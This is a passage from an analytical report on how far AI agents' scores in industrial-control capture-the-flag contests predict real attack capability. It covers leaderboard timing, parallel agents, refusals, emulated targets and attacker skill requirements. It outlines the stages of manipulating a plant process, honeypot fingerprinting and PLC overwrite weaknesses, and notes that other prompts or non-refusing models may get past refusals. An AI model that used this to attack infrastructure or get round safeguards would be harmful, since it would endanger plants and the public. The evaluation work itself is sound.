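A peak rank like "first at hour 7" depends heavily on when someone checks the leaderboard. An early lead mostly shows how quickly an agent solves the challenges it finds easy. In the March 2025 contest, CAI was 22nd when it stopped after three hours, but it finished 859th as other teams kept playing. Anthropic describes a June 2025 contest in which Claude kept going. It solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place, then solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th.

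### Copies, attempts and money

An AI entrant can also improve its score by running more copies of itself. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used "one or multiple agents" at a time in the Dragos contest but do not say how many. The human teams averaged fewer than two members.

Running several copies of an agent mainly adds speed, because the copies can work on different challenges at once. Anthropic did this in the March 2025 contest and suggested that one agent for each of the 20 challenges might have been faster still. Speed affected the ranking. Claude started 32 minutes late and finished 30th of 161 teams. Anthropic calculates that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time. The delay alone moved it from first to fourth among the eight AI teams.

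However, more copies do not guarantee a good result. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports on a contest in which student teams of eight and an Anthropic team of up to 32 agents defended networks. The agents had little help from staff and finished seventh of 11.

Copies can also make repeated attempts at the same challenge. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

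1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that solves a challenge one time in ten would have a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts if the attempts were independent. The real chance is lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Still, a report that gives only the number of challenges solved can make an unreliable agent look reliable. The Dragos contest has no penalty for wrong answers, so a failed attempt uses up only time and computing. An intruder in a plant may not get 30 tries, because a failed one can crash a device or alert the defenders.

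A team with more money can run more copies of an agent and use better models. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) is a contestant's account of a general contest at the BSidesSF conference that year. He ran Claude Code on a $100-a-month subscription, watched several windows at once and occasionally steered the agent. He solved almost every challenge but came nowhere near winning. Sixteen teams solved everything, so the order at the top depended on speed. The top ten had automated the whole process with software that checked for new challenges, started several agents on each one and submitted the flags.

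The winning team ran different models in parallel. A small, fast model took the easiest challenges while a slower one did the longest reasoning, and a coordinating model passed discoveries between them. When one agent got stuck, the coordinator restarted it with what the others had found. First place under these conditions partly measures engineering and budget.

The cost of the Dragos run is hard to judge. Alias Robotics gives it as €1.44 for 24 hours, without a breakdown. The company's follow-up paper by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues shows how such a low figure could arise. In that paper, the scaffold uses alias1 for most steps and switches to a more expensive model when signs of uncertainty appear. The paper puts the cost of a billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, at $119 with this arrangement and $5,940 with the expensive model alone. But it counts alias1 as costing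 almost nothing because subscribers pay a flat fee for unlimited use, although someone still has to pay for the computers that run it.

None of this makes a score invalid. An attacker can buy computing power too, so a result that took 50 agents still shows something 50 agents can do. The cost matters because it indicates who could afford to repeat the result.

### Refusals

A low score can mean that a model refused to do the tasks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried some of the Dragos challenges with Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a similar set-up. It refused tasks in malware analysis, reverse engineering and threat classification, even though the researchers explained in the prompts that the tasks were part of a contest. On one forensic challenge it stopped before using any tools, while CAI unpacked the supplied archive and continued.

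The paper does not report how many challenges Claude Code refused, or how it did on those it accepted. It also compares its authors' own product, CAI, with a competitor's, and attributes the difference to CAI's specialisation and a safety design that takes context into account. The examples show that refusals happened, but not how much they would have changed a full contest score.

Other contests suggest that refusals vary widely. Palisade's Claude Code entry solved as many challenges as CAI in the first of the March 2025 contests. The BSidesSF contestant used Claude Code with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a prompt that did little more than ask it to solve the challenge. Neither contest focused on industrial control, and tasks built around malware may trigger more refusals than ordinary puzzles.

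A refused challenge and a failed one both earn zero points on a leaderboard, but they have very different implications for a forecast. A refusal limits what someone can do with that product on that day, but a different prompt, a new version or a model without the same safeguards may get around it. To learn whether a model can carry out an attack, an evaluator has to count refusals separately from failures, and preferably repeat the test with a version that does not refuse.

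### Human teams that use AI

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare the AI entry with the other Dragos entrants, which they call human teams, but neither they nor Dragos report whether those teams used AI. Some probably did. Include Security's contestant recalls that almost half the players in the room at BSidesSF in 2025 had ChatGPT open.

By 2026, strong teams commonly used AI. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* analyses that year's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for companies' security teams in which agents had designated accounts. Fifty-four teams, including 17 of the top 25 and 33 of the top 100, had a total of 93 such accounts. Only 46 of the accounts were active, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026).

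Hack The Box warns that this association does not prove that agents made the teams better, since strong teams may adopt new tools sooner. The agent accounts earned 4.6% of all points, but AI's true share is probably higher, because an answer that a player gets from a chatbot and submits under their own name counts as human.

The pattern is even clearer in picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon's contest for students and other learners. In 2021, the top team finished 5,150 points ahead of the team in 50th place. In 2026, the top 50 teams all had the maximum score. Kearns and colleagues report that the median time before someone solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five minutes in 2026. Across the whole field, teams solved more than 18% of the hard challenges, up from between 5% and 7%.

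Kearns and colleagues could not see which tools the players used, so they rule out other causes to argue that AI explains the results. They judge that the 2026 challenges were as difficult as earlier ones. Leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, but these solves came within minutes and from the top teams. If the contest had attracted more talented people, they would expect performance to rise uniformly, but players who returned after 2023 improved their relative position less often than earlier returners.

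The last argument is the weakest, since a returning player's percentile can fall just because the newcomers are better, as Kearns and colleagues partly acknowledge. The timing of the early solves is more convincing, and AI seems the most likely explanation. They conclude that the platform can't reliably distinguish a participant who understands a solution from one who has merely obtained it.

This makes ranks from different years hard to compare. Include Security's contestant, playing alone, came fifth at BSidesSF in 2025. He estimates that he would have come about 75th in 2026 without a language model. Sixth place in a future Dragos contest would therefore not be equivalent to CAI's sixth place in 2025, even if the challenges were equally hard.

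It is unclear which way this biases the 2025 comparison. If some of CAI's rivals used AI, unaided people would presumably have done worse, and the agent's lead over them would be larger than the table suggests. The 37% compares one heavily automated entrant with five teams whose methods nobody recorded, so it does not measure AI against humans.

Hack The Box attempted a cleaner comparison at its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025, where AI-augmented and human-only teams faced the same challenges. Across all active teams, the AI-augmented teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Among the top 5%, the ratio fell to 1.69, although the best AI-augmented teams worked three to four times faster. The strongest human team completed all 36 challenges, and the strongest AI team 32.

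A human team finished NeuroGrid and the best AI team did not, so the contest still measures something. This weakens the argument of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who won $50,000 for first place among the AI teams and cite the win as proof that puzzle-board contests are obsolete. According to Hack The Box, the AI-augmented teams often had a person in the loop, so NeuroGrid does not isolate the agents' own ability either. It is also difficult to verify that people in an online contest are working without AI.

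Supervising contestants in person makes that much easier, as at the LakeCTF final, where EPFL banned language models. Kearns and colleagues expect meaningful comparisons between people to move to classrooms, clubs and local events, where participants can see how others work. But ten teams in a room provide a much rougher baseline than 1,200 online. No industrial contest is known to have held a supervised event without AI since language models became good at these tasks.

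### What a usable report must state

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues criticise AI laboratories for publishing contest results without the details needed to interpret them. They complain that Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 omits the scaffold, the tokens used and the cost, and that some challenges took up to 30 attempts. The criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to their own account of the Dragos contest, which describes the scaffold, the main model and its settings, and the hours of play, but omits the number of agents, the attempts per challenge, the tokens used and the share of the work that other models did.

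A usable report would give these details for each challenge, along with any hints the operators opened and guidance they gave. A reader could then separate the challenges the agent solved alone on the first attempt from those that took a hint, a second model and guidance from an engineer. The report would list refusals in a separate column. If the operators stopped early, it would state whether they had planned to.

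A report of a ranking should give the final place first, identify any peak as temporary, and state which teams it counts. Two papers by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give different rankings for CAI in what is apparently the same contest, Hack The Box's match between AI and human teams in March 2025. The first places it 20th of 403 teams, in the top 5%, and the second places it 21st of 163, in the top 13%.

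An entrant can't know what tools its rivals used, so organisers would have to supply that information. Dragos could ask teams to declare their use of AI and give agents designated accounts, as Hack The Box does. Dragos could also confirm an AI entrant's result. It named only its top five teams, so the public evidence for CAI's sixth place comes from the company that built the agent, ran it and wrote the paper.

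## Whether the challenges need industrial knowledge

Even if CAI had solved its 32 Dragos challenges without help, its score would predict its ability to attack a plant only if the challenges required the skills that such an attack needs. Checking this second premise requires a list of those skills.

To change an industrial process in a planned way, an attacker has to:

1. reach the control network
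2. recognise which devices are on it and what they do
3. use their protocols to read data and send commands
4. understand the process well enough to know which commands matter
5. produce a chosen physical effect
6. sustain that effect against the control logic, the safety systems and the operators

Someone who breaks into office networks already knows a good deal about reaching a network and can learn from manuals how to recognise industrial devices and use their protocols, but understanding and controlling the industrial process takes engineering knowledge. In the Georgetown University policy brief *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, Cary and Cebul (2020) say attackers need "the skill of a traditional hacker and the knowledge of an industrial engineer".

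### Process comprehension

Green, Krotofil and Abbasi coined the term "process comprehension" for the engineering part of industrial knowledge in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017). It means understanding the components and characteristics that let a system safely deliver a service such as water treatment, including the physical equipment as well as the computers.

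To show how much this involves, they built a small testbed with two water tanks and commercial controllers, and set out to flood the second tank. The attack requires starting a pump and opening a valve, but the attacker first has to find out which addresses in the PLC's memory correspond to them, and that the PLC must be in manual mode. Some routes are impossible because check valves let water flow in only one direction. Falsifying the local operator's screen is not enough to hide the attack, because the first tank has an extra sensor connected to a separate unit that can alert remote operators.

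No single source contained all this information. A copy of the PLC program from an engineer's computer had comments that identified the valve, but the version read directly from the controller had none. Green and colleagues call an uncommented program extremely difficult to analyse without other information. An attacker might fill the gaps from the operator screen's configuration, traffic recordings, piping drawings, or the historian, a database of past readings. The attacker would then have to repeat the work at the next plant, even one of the same type, because its scale and equipment would differ.

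A chemical plant is harder still. *Rocking the pocket book* (Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and adhesives. The simulation has 43 measurements and 26 variables that an attacker could manipulate. The attacker's goal was to reduce production over a long period without anyone suspecting an attack.

Several obstacles had nothing to do with computer security. No instrument measured the composition of what left the reactor, so the attacker could not directly see how much production had fallen. The documentation was wrong about which pressure one of the valves controlled. Two of the reactor's seven controls, even when changed only slightly, pushed the process to an operating or safety limit within minutes or hours, and exceeding a safety limit would shut the plant down. Some of this behaviour is not in any diagram, so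 an attacker has to learn it by experimenting on the running plant, which gives the defenders a chance to notice.

Krotofil and colleagues divide an attack on a control system into access, discovery, control, damage and cleanup, and say that only access closely resembles traditional hacking. They write that "breaking into a system is not the same as breaking a system". In *What You Always Wanted and Now Can*, a conference talk from the same year, Krotofil and Larsen (2015) argued that anyone who ignores the physical process misses the steps most specific to attacking control systems.

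Attackers do not always need to understand the industrial process fully, however. Cary and Cebul contrast Stuxnet, which destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, with CRASHOVERRIDE, the malware that blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016. The attackers behind Stuxnet reportedly tested it on many of the machines involved in enrichment. CRASHOVERRIDE made up for missing information by guessing device names. It caused a blackout of a few hours but no lasting damage, and its attempt to disrupt the grid's protective features failed. Attackers who know less about the process can still do harm, but they have less control over what kind.

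### Where the Dragos points were

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list the points available in each category of the 2025 Dragos contest. The table includes the two challenges that CAI failed.

| Category | Challenges | Points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics | 8 | 5,800 | 28% |
| ICS hardware | 4 | 3,600 | 18% |
| Reverse engineering and traffic analysis | 5 | 3,600 | 18% |
| ICS traffic analysis | 5 | 3,200 | 16% |
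| Binary analysis | 3 | 1,800 | 9% |
| ICS Windows event logs | 2 | 1,200 | 6% |
| Trivia | 4 | 800 | 4% |
| Phishing and initial access | 2 | 400 | 2% |
| Introduction | 1 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Total | 34 | 20,500 | 100% |

Judging by the category names, roughly a third to a half of the contest's points were for industrial challenges. ICS traffic and ICS hardware together were worth 6,800 points, or 33% of the total. Adding reverse engineering with traffic analysis brings this to 10,400 points, or 51%.

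The challenges themselves suggest that the true share was lower. cvestone copied the text of four of the five ICS traffic challenges. Players had to:

- identify the version of Windows on the computer that made a recording
- extract a hidden message from a text file
- repair a damaged recording and find when a time server had replied
- correct an error in another recording and read a timestamp from a packet of a kind that ordinary networks use for diagnostics

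None of these four questions is about an industrial protocol. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say this category covers the protocols Modbus and DNP3, and the fifth challenge may well have involved them.

The same is true of the three reverse engineering and traffic challenges that cvestone copied. One hides a message in a four-colour image, another asks for a configuration file in traffic from an office computer, and the third hides a message in data about alloy research. The three categories that make up the 51% contain 14 challenges. The published text covers seven, none of which seems to need industrial knowledge.

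Of the four hardware challenges, only Moot Force, the 1,000-point challenge that CAI failed, has any public description. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, it withstood brute-force guessing and timing attacks, which try to work out a secret from how long a program takes to respond. They also call it a "binary", meaning a compiled program. It may therefore have been a password puzzle in a program taken from a device, with no industrial process involved.

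No documented challenge awarded points for changing a running process. In Dragos' summary of the story behind the contest, the attack ends when the intruder moves into the control system, the point at which an attack on the process would begin. If any challenge involved a running process, it was probably one of the hardware challenges, so at most about 18% of the points came from such work.

A team that skipped the hardware category and failed the challenge that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say nobody solved could still have earned 16,300 points, only 200 fewer than the team in tenth place.

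Alias Robotics' promotional case study describes the contest very differently. It credits CAI with exploiting flaws in PLC logic, bypassing logins on operator screens, and carrying out multi-stage attacks that manipulated the control system, but it does not link any of these to a named challenge. The company's paper works through only one challenge in detail, which involves searching a Windows program for readable text.

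In one challenge in cvestone's record, someone has left a web browser open on the operator screen for a heating system, and players must examine the computer's files for a "calling card". The task is browser forensics, although the computer also runs an operator screen. The hardware category may have contained PLC exploitation, but until the company says which challenge involved it, the paper's table is better evidence of what CAI did than the promotional page.

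### What a contestant does to get the flag

The text search challenge depended little on its industrial story, in which an intern working for the attackers has left a program called danger.exe on a company computer. Players had to inspect the file without running it. A hint said the task was "way simpler than string theory", a pun on "string", the programmers' word for text. CAI found the answer by searching the file for readable text containing the word "flag", a search it ran 26 seconds after starting. The challenge was worth 400 points, as much as both phishing challenges together. The task would have been the same if the intern had left the file on a bank's computer, and it needs none of the six skills on the list.

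Traffic recordings are harder to classify. A Modbus register holds 16 bits, enough for two letters, so an organiser can spell out a flag across a row of registers. The contestant has to find the data in the Modbus messages and convert the numbers to text, which takes some knowledge of the protocol. But the contestant can stop once the numbers form words, or a picture as in the Red Alert ICS challenge that DomainTools described, whereas an attacker in a plant would have to work out what each register stands for.

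Other questions about recordings require more industrial knowledge. hm-seclab's *POWER* describes a challenge from the Singapore contest CISS in which players had to find the PLC with the highest network address in traffic from a power system. They had to tell the PLCs from the other machines, but they didn't need to know what any PLC controlled. In a University of Bristol contest, contestants had to identify when an intruder connected to an industrial network. birb007 (2023), a participant, reasoned that a machine that only read Modbus values was probably the supervisory system, collecting data from a PLC. This inference depends on knowing what normal industrial traffic looks like.

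Even reading a PLC program may take little industrial knowledge. *spy plc* (2025) describes a challenge built around a program for monitoring temperature, humidity, pressure and gas. The player gave ChatGPT the program and asked it to solve the challenge. ChatGPT identified that the program calculated its warnings from the wrong variables, much as a programmer would spot a bug in any other code. The program used descriptive names such as "HighPress" for its warnings, while the uncommented program in Green and colleagues' testbed had no such names.

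Files alone can still test whether competitors understand the industrial process, if the organisers supply the right ones. For a 2021 contest about a brewery, Dragos made it a requirement to provide real piping and instrumentation drawings. According to Dragos' *Defending SOGARD*, the contest also used project files for maintaining a PLC and showed why some problems need several sources of information. Combining drawings with controller files resembles what Green and colleagues had to do before they could flood the tank.

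A few contests reveal the flag only when the process reaches a certain state. In *industrial intrusion ctf*, shaked-shai describes a 2025 challenge from the training company TryHackMe in which the flag appeared when a gate opened. The player had to use the Modbus protocol to produce a chosen physical effect, at least in a simulation. This required little understanding of the process, because the player could change on/off values and see whether the gate opened. An intruder could not safely experiment like this in a plant.

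A challenge in Hack The Box's 2026 Cyber Apocalypse contest added a safeguard. In its simulated power system, an interlock, a rule that blocks unsafe actions, prevented a breaker from closing. The flag was in the alarm that appeared after the player forced the system past the interlock. The operator screen did not accept commands, but it showed immediately whether each step had worked. A player's account, *HTB Cyber Apocalypse 2026*, calls the supplied traffic recording "both the credential and the manual". Players had to affect the process to get the flag, but the organisers gave them much of the information that a real attacker would have to collect.

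The table matches these challenges, and two from earlier contests, to the skills that an attack needs.

| Challenge | Skills from the list that it needs |
|---|---|
| danger.exe | None |
| Firewall and PLC at S4, 2018 | Reaching the control network |
| PLC with the highest address in a power system | Recognising devices |
| Intruder in the Bristol recording | Recognising devices, reading protocols |
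| Modbus values that spell a flag | Reading a protocol |
| Brewery drawings and PLC files | Recognising devices, understanding the process |
| Gate that opens | Using a protocol, producing an effect |
| Breaker behind an interlock | Using a protocol, producing an effect, overcoming one safeguard |
| Live round on the SWaT water plant, 2016 | Using protocols, understanding the process, producing an effect, avoiding detection |

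Industrial contests can therefore test every skill on the list to some degree. But an agent that has solved an industrial challenge may have done anything from searching text to controlling a working water plant.

### Why ordinary IT skills still matter

Organisers have a good reason to include so many IT challenges. In *2nd Annual DISC 2022 Capture the Flag a Success*, Dragos justified the contest's phishing tasks by writing that "Most OT breaches are still involving IT and general office equipment". A contest without IT challenges would misrepresent how attackers get into plants. An agent that is good at IT intrusion has the main skill for Stage 1 of the kill chain, and some harmful attacks need little more. Cary and Cebul point out that attackers using ransomware, or malware that overwrites critical software, may only need access to the network.

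IT skills also help with process comprehension. Green and colleagues note that ordinary hacking tools are enough to get PLC programs and piping drawings from engineers' computers and backup servers. General knowledge of the chemistry is even easier to get, since Krotofil and colleagues found plenty of published material on how to make vinyl acetate. A language model may have learned much of this material in training, which would give it an advantage over a human hacker with no engineering background. It would still need information about the particular plant, and someone would have to find out how that plant responds to changes.

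The Dragos challenges may not test IT intrusion well, because players mostly investigate what an intruder has already done. In one event-log challenge, for example, players have to identify the built-in Windows tool that the intruder used to bring in other software. Someone who can do this has learned a technique that attackers use, but has not had to find a way into a network that nobody designed to be solvable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge part of this difference, saying that contest challenges have clear goals and known solutions and that mistakes have no real consequences.

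The score is therefore moderate evidence that CAI could help with Stage 1, and weak evidence about Stage 2. It is stronger evidence that CAI could help defenders investigate an incident, which is the use the paper emphasises, because those defenders work with files, logs and recordings.

### The same task without the industry

An evaluator could measure how much a challenge depends on industrial knowledge by also testing agents on a version without the industrial content. The hidden data, the number of steps and the hints would stay the same. For danger.exe, this would only mean moving the story to an office. The numbers from the Modbus recording could go into an ordinary network protocol of similar complexity. The interlock challenge could become a puzzle about abstract switches, with the same rule about which ones can close.

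The agent would then attempt both versions, starting afresh each time so that it could not reuse an answer. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the quantity of interest is:

*d* = *p*(IT version) − *p*(industrial version)

A clearly positive *d* would mean that the industrial content makes the challenge harder for that agent. A negative *d* could mean that the content helps, perhaps because a name like "inlet valve" is a useful clue. A value near zero could mean either that the challenge never needed industrial knowledge or that the agent already had it.

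Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit CAI with competence in industrial protocols, as well as malware and forensics, without special training for any category. The model may have picked up industrial knowledge in its general training, or the challenges may have needed very little. To distinguish the two, an evaluator could also give both versions of a challenge to people who work in IT security but have no industrial experience. If they did equally well on both, it would be an IT challenge even if it were categorized as industrial.

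The comparison would need many attempts. For a challenge that an agent solves about half the time, 50 independent attempts at each version give a standard error of 10 percentage points for *d*, so only a gap of about 20 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. Easy challenges would not reveal a difference in solve rates. CAI, for example, failed only two Dragos challenges, so removing the industrial content could have raised its total by two at most. The evaluator would have to use harder challenges or compare how long the agent took on each version.

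Dragos is in a good position to run this test because it has the original files, and it could publish the difference for each category without releasing any challenges. The test may not work for some challenges. If a contestant has to predict how fast a tank will fill, or which safeguard will act first, an evaluator cannot remove the industrial process without removing the problem. Such a challenge almost certainly needs industrial knowledge.

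## How emulated devices differ from real equipment

For a challenge about filling a tank, organisers can use a real tank, a simulation that calculates the water level, or a program that marks the tank as full when it receives the right command. All three can release the same flag. The third premise, that the targets behave like real equipment where it matters, therefore depends on which kind of target a contest uses.

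### Six kinds of target

A traffic recording from a real plant is the simplest target. It preserves the protocol's syntax, any vendor-specific functions the devices used, the time of each message, and traces of any device failures during the recording. Contestants can see how a controller responded to messages from others, but they cannot get a response to their own or cause a failure.

A protocol imitator can answer common messages in the correct format while simulating very little of the device. Conpot, for example, imitates industrial controllers over protocols such as Modbus and Siemens' S7, and GasPot imitates the gauges that monitor fuel tanks at petrol stations. Both are honeypots, decoys that defenders put on a network to attract attackers and record what they do. *LLMPot* (2024), a paper on industrial honeypots, lists no control logic for Conpot, so no program compares a level with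 a set point and adjusts a valve.

Attackers can often tell an emulated device from a real one. *Rouxii* (2026) describes earlier research that found the honeypots GasPot and Conpot on the internet by their incomplete protocols and unchanging replies. Another team distinguished industrial honeypots from real devices by timing their replies to a basic network message. According to *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, GasPot answered faster than the real gauge it imitates. GasPot also supported only five of the protocol's commands at first, and it used Linux-style line endings, which real gauges do not use.

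A software PLC runs real control logic on an ordinary computer. One open-source example, OpenPLC, follows IEC 61131-3, the international standard for PLC programming. The OpenPLC Project describes it as the only controller with fully published source code, which makes it popular with researchers. If an attacker sends a software PLC a false command, the running program may reverse it, and organisers can attach a simulated process. In *Hacking the connected plant*, Soullié and Torrents (2025) offered a guided four-hour, CTF-style exercise at that year's DEF CON, with software PLCs controlling a small simulated process. They presented software PLCs as part of the next generation of industrial control. Such a target may closely resemble the equipment at a plant that uses software PLCs, but it does not reproduce the functions and flaws of another manufacturer's hardware.

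Emulated firmware preserves many of those flaws. Firmware is the software a manufacturer builds into a device, and researchers can run it on an ordinary computer if they imitate the hardware around it, including peripherals such as timers and communication chips. *FlexEmu* (2025) cites a count of more than 2,790 different peripherals for microcontrollers based on ARM Cortex, a single family of processors.

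Emulators therefore approximate much of the hardware. *What Your Firmware Tells You Is Not How You Should Emulate It* (2022) gives the example of firmware from a real PLC that communicates over Modbus. The emulator has no record of when the hardware should interrupt the program, or with which signal, so it tries combinations blindly. This can keep the firmware running without reproducing the device's behaviour. Current tools still have this problem. In an example from *Reactive Peripheral Modeling for Faithful Firmware Rehosting* (2026), Bluetooth firmware may read old or meaningless data instead of the attacker's message, so the realistic attack is not tested.

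A more realistic option is to connect a real PLC to a simulated process, which is called hardware-in-the-loop. In *ICSLure*, Pironti, Furfaro and colleagues (2025) connected a Siemens PLC to a simulated wind turbine. A small computer converted the simulated wind and rotor speeds into voltages on the PLC's inputs, and sent the PLC's commands for two brakes and the generator back to the simulation. The simulated turbine could develop a fault if it ran too far outside its operating range. Pironti and colleagues argue that a real device's timing, protocol responses and electrical behaviour are extremely hard to emulate. But they had no control program from a real turbine, so they wrote a simplified one, and they removed energy demand from the turbine model.

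Organisers can also use a real PLC to control a real process, as in the live round of the 2016 SWaT contest, so they don't need an accurate model of the pumps and water.

The table is a rough guide to what each kind of target preserves.

| Target | Protocol syntax | Vendor-specific functions | Timing | Firmware flaws | Fault states | Process dynamics | Interlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
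| Recorded file | As recorded | As recorded | As recorded | No | As recorded | As recorded | Traces only |
| Protocol imitator | Common messages | Few | No | No | Few or none | No | No |
| Software PLC | Yes | Few | Partly | Only its own | Few | If simulated | If programmed |
| Emulated firmware | Mostly | Many | Poorly | Many | Some | If simulated | If programmed |
| Real PLC, simulated process | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the PLC | Yes | Those of the PLC | As modelled | As modelled |
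| Real PLC, real process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If installed |

The boundaries between the categories in the table are blurred. *Towards Flexible Security Testing of OT Devices* (2020) describes a smooth transition between simulation, emulation and virtualisation. A contest may also combine several kinds of target.

None of the six includes operators unless the organisers supply them. In *Cyber Range for Industrial Control Systems (CR-ICS) for Simulating Attack Scenarios*, Khan, Volpatto and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on a simulated gas turbine. The attacker runs the turbine too hot and falsifies the power reading on the operator's screen. The operator might still notice, because the fuel valve position and exhaust temperature also change. A target with no one watching the screen lacks this obstacle, even if the turbine model is excellent.

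### A tank that takes 50 seconds to overflow

An invented example shows how much a missing control program can matter. A tank has straight sides and a floor area of 1 square metre. Water enters at 10 litres a second, none leaves, and the level is 50 cm below the rim. The level rises by:

*h* = *Q* × *t* / *A*

Here *Q* is the inflow, *t* is the time the valve stays open and *A* is the floor area. Ten litres is 0.01 cubic metres, so the level rises 1 cm per second and the tank overflows after 50 seconds.

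A PLC controls the inlet valve and repeats its program every 0.1 seconds. *Cyber-attack TTP analysis for EPES systems* (2023), a paper on attacks on power systems, explains that the PLC updates the valve only at the end of each cycle. Suppose the program keeps the valve closed at the current level and an attacker sends a single false command to open it. If the controller overwrites that command after one full cycle, the level has risen 1 mm of the 500 mm to the rim.

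A protocol imitator has no program to overwrite the attacker's command, so the value the attacker writes stays in place. If the organisers have linked the flag to that value, the contestant receives the flag at once, whereas the level in a real tank would have risen by a millimetre at most in that time.

The water would rise even a millimetre only if the valve opened and closed instantly. A motorised valve that takes several seconds to open would hardly move in a tenth of a second. If the valve stayed open longer, an alarm 30 cm below the rim would sound after 20 seconds, leaving an operator 30 seconds to respond. A separate level switch might shut off the water first. If the tank also drained at 4 litres a second, it would take about 83 seconds to overflow instead of 50.

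The example also assumes that the program sets the valve in every cycle. Real programs do not always do this, so the attack may be easier than it looks. *PCaaD* (2021), a study of Siemens PLCs, reports that values refreshed in every cycle are difficult to overwrite reliably, while a default value can stay changed after one command. *An Earth-Shattering Kaboom*, by the security company Rapid7, describes a similar weakness on a physical test bench, where Rapid7 staff had deliberately left some variables unset during parts of the program. A false value in one of these variables lasted until the program next set it. If the tank's program had such a gap, one command might be enough to flood the floor.

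The organisers could correct the imitator's mistake without real equipment by using a software PLC, the formula for the water level, and a rule that releases the flag only when the level reaches the rim. A real PLC with no tank attached, like the one at S4 in 2018, would not correct it, because the outcome also depends on the control program and the water. Expensive hardware can therefore be less faithful than a simple simulation for some attacks.

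### Errors in both directions

An emulated device makes an attack too easy if it ignores the control program or if it cannot crash, since a careless intruder can crash real equipment. *A Survey of Industrial Control System Testbeds* (Holm, Karresand and colleagues, 2015) cites CERN tests, published in 2006, in which an ordinary vulnerability scanner crashed 18% of the PLCs. The figure is old, but much plant equipment is also old, and Rapid7 still warns, in an account updated in 2025, that scans can make older devices run out of memory or crash.

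If a scan crashes a real device, the crash would probably ruin an attempt to control a process quietly, but it might be enough to halt production. Testing on an emulator that never crashes when scanned would therefore overstate an agent's ability to control a process quietly and could hide its ability to halt production.

Emulators can also make an attack too hard by leaving out real flaws. Holm and colleagues point out that a simulation cannot show whether a device is open to a buffer overflow, because the simulator runs different code. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data to an area of memory than that area can hold. An agent that could break into a particular PLC through its firmware would get no credit for this against Conpot.

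Emulated firmware reduces the differences from real equipment but does not remove them. According to *Firmware Re-hosting Through Static Binary-level Porting* (2021), low fidelity can be enough for fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs to find crashes. It is not enough for assessing vulnerabilities, because an exploit developed on the emulator has to work on the real device.

Emulators also have their own weaknesses. *Security Issues on the OpenPLC project and corresponding solutions* (2025), a thesis, identifies several vulnerabilities in OpenPLC's design and presents an attack tailored to it that alters the running control program. *Rouxii* treats the honeypots Conpot and GasPot as systems to attack once an intruder has recognised them. An agent that exploits such a weakness has demonstrated hacking skill, but an evaluator can learn little from the exploit about a plant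 that uses other controllers.

An agent may also recognise that the target is fake and stop. *Rouxii* reports that earlier research generally assumed real attackers do this. It also cites a census of about 150,000 apparent industrial devices on the internet, in which roughly one in five were honeypots or otherwise anomalous. Suspicion would therefore help a real attacker, but an agent that abandons a contest target because the target's replies never change scores zero.

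Evaluators have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A score on emulated devices may be too high for one attack and too low for another, and measuring either error requires a real device for comparison.

### How testbed builders check fidelity

Few builders of industrial testbeds have compared emulated devices with real equipment. Holm and colleagues searched the research literature up to December 2014 and found 30 testbeds, some of them only planned. The 23 that described their field devices, such as PLCs, used simulation, real hardware or both, but none used emulated or virtualised devices. Only 12 described the physical process, and all of them simulated it.

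Nineteen of the 30 did not discuss fidelity. Seven relied on studies of real systems or their builders' experience, and four on published standards. Only two gave measurements that others could use to check the results. One compared 11 features of Modbus traffic, such as packet size and the number of errors. The other checked whether the testbed could keep up with seven physical processes. It kept up with six, but the seventh, a power-grid model, needed each step calculated within 24 milliseconds, and the testbed took 155.

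Newer work pays more attention to fidelity but is not always more precise about it. *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (Alqahtani and Hammoudeh, 2026) rates 24 testbeds, 16 as high fidelity, 8 as medium and none as low. High fidelity means real industrial hardware or hardware-in-the-loop, medium means a realistic virtual or emulated environment, and low means a simplified simulation.

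The ratings do not always follow the definitions. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh describe two of the highly rated testbeds as virtual environments, but they give a physical laboratory at Sam Houston State University only a medium rating. This may be justified. *ICS-SimLab* (2025) notes that critics found one testbed too simple even though it had a real water tank, sensors, actuators and a PLC. A single rating does not show whether a target is faithful in the respects that matter for a particular attack.

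*Virtualization of Industrial Control System Testbeds for Cybersecurity* examines how closely a virtual testbed matches a physical one, and argues that this validation is necessary because researchers draw all their conclusions from the testbed. Evaluators could make the same comparison for agents by running most attempts in software and repeating a sample on hardware. If an agent succeeded in 80 of 100 virtual attempts but only 5 of 20 physical ones, the virtual score would clearly be too high for that task. Similar success rates would justify more confidence in the virtual score, at least for that task and equipment.

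### Why organisers still use software

Building a physical testbed takes a lot of money, labour and time, according to *Pains, Gains and PLCs*, which draws lessons from building one in a laboratory. The paper says researchers still do it because simulations rest on simplified assumptions and cannot always reproduce every state of a device. Khan and colleagues consider the cost of a range built from real equipment prohibitive for almost everyone except governments. Their example is an electric grid testbed at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, with a 61-mile power loop, seven substations and a control centre.

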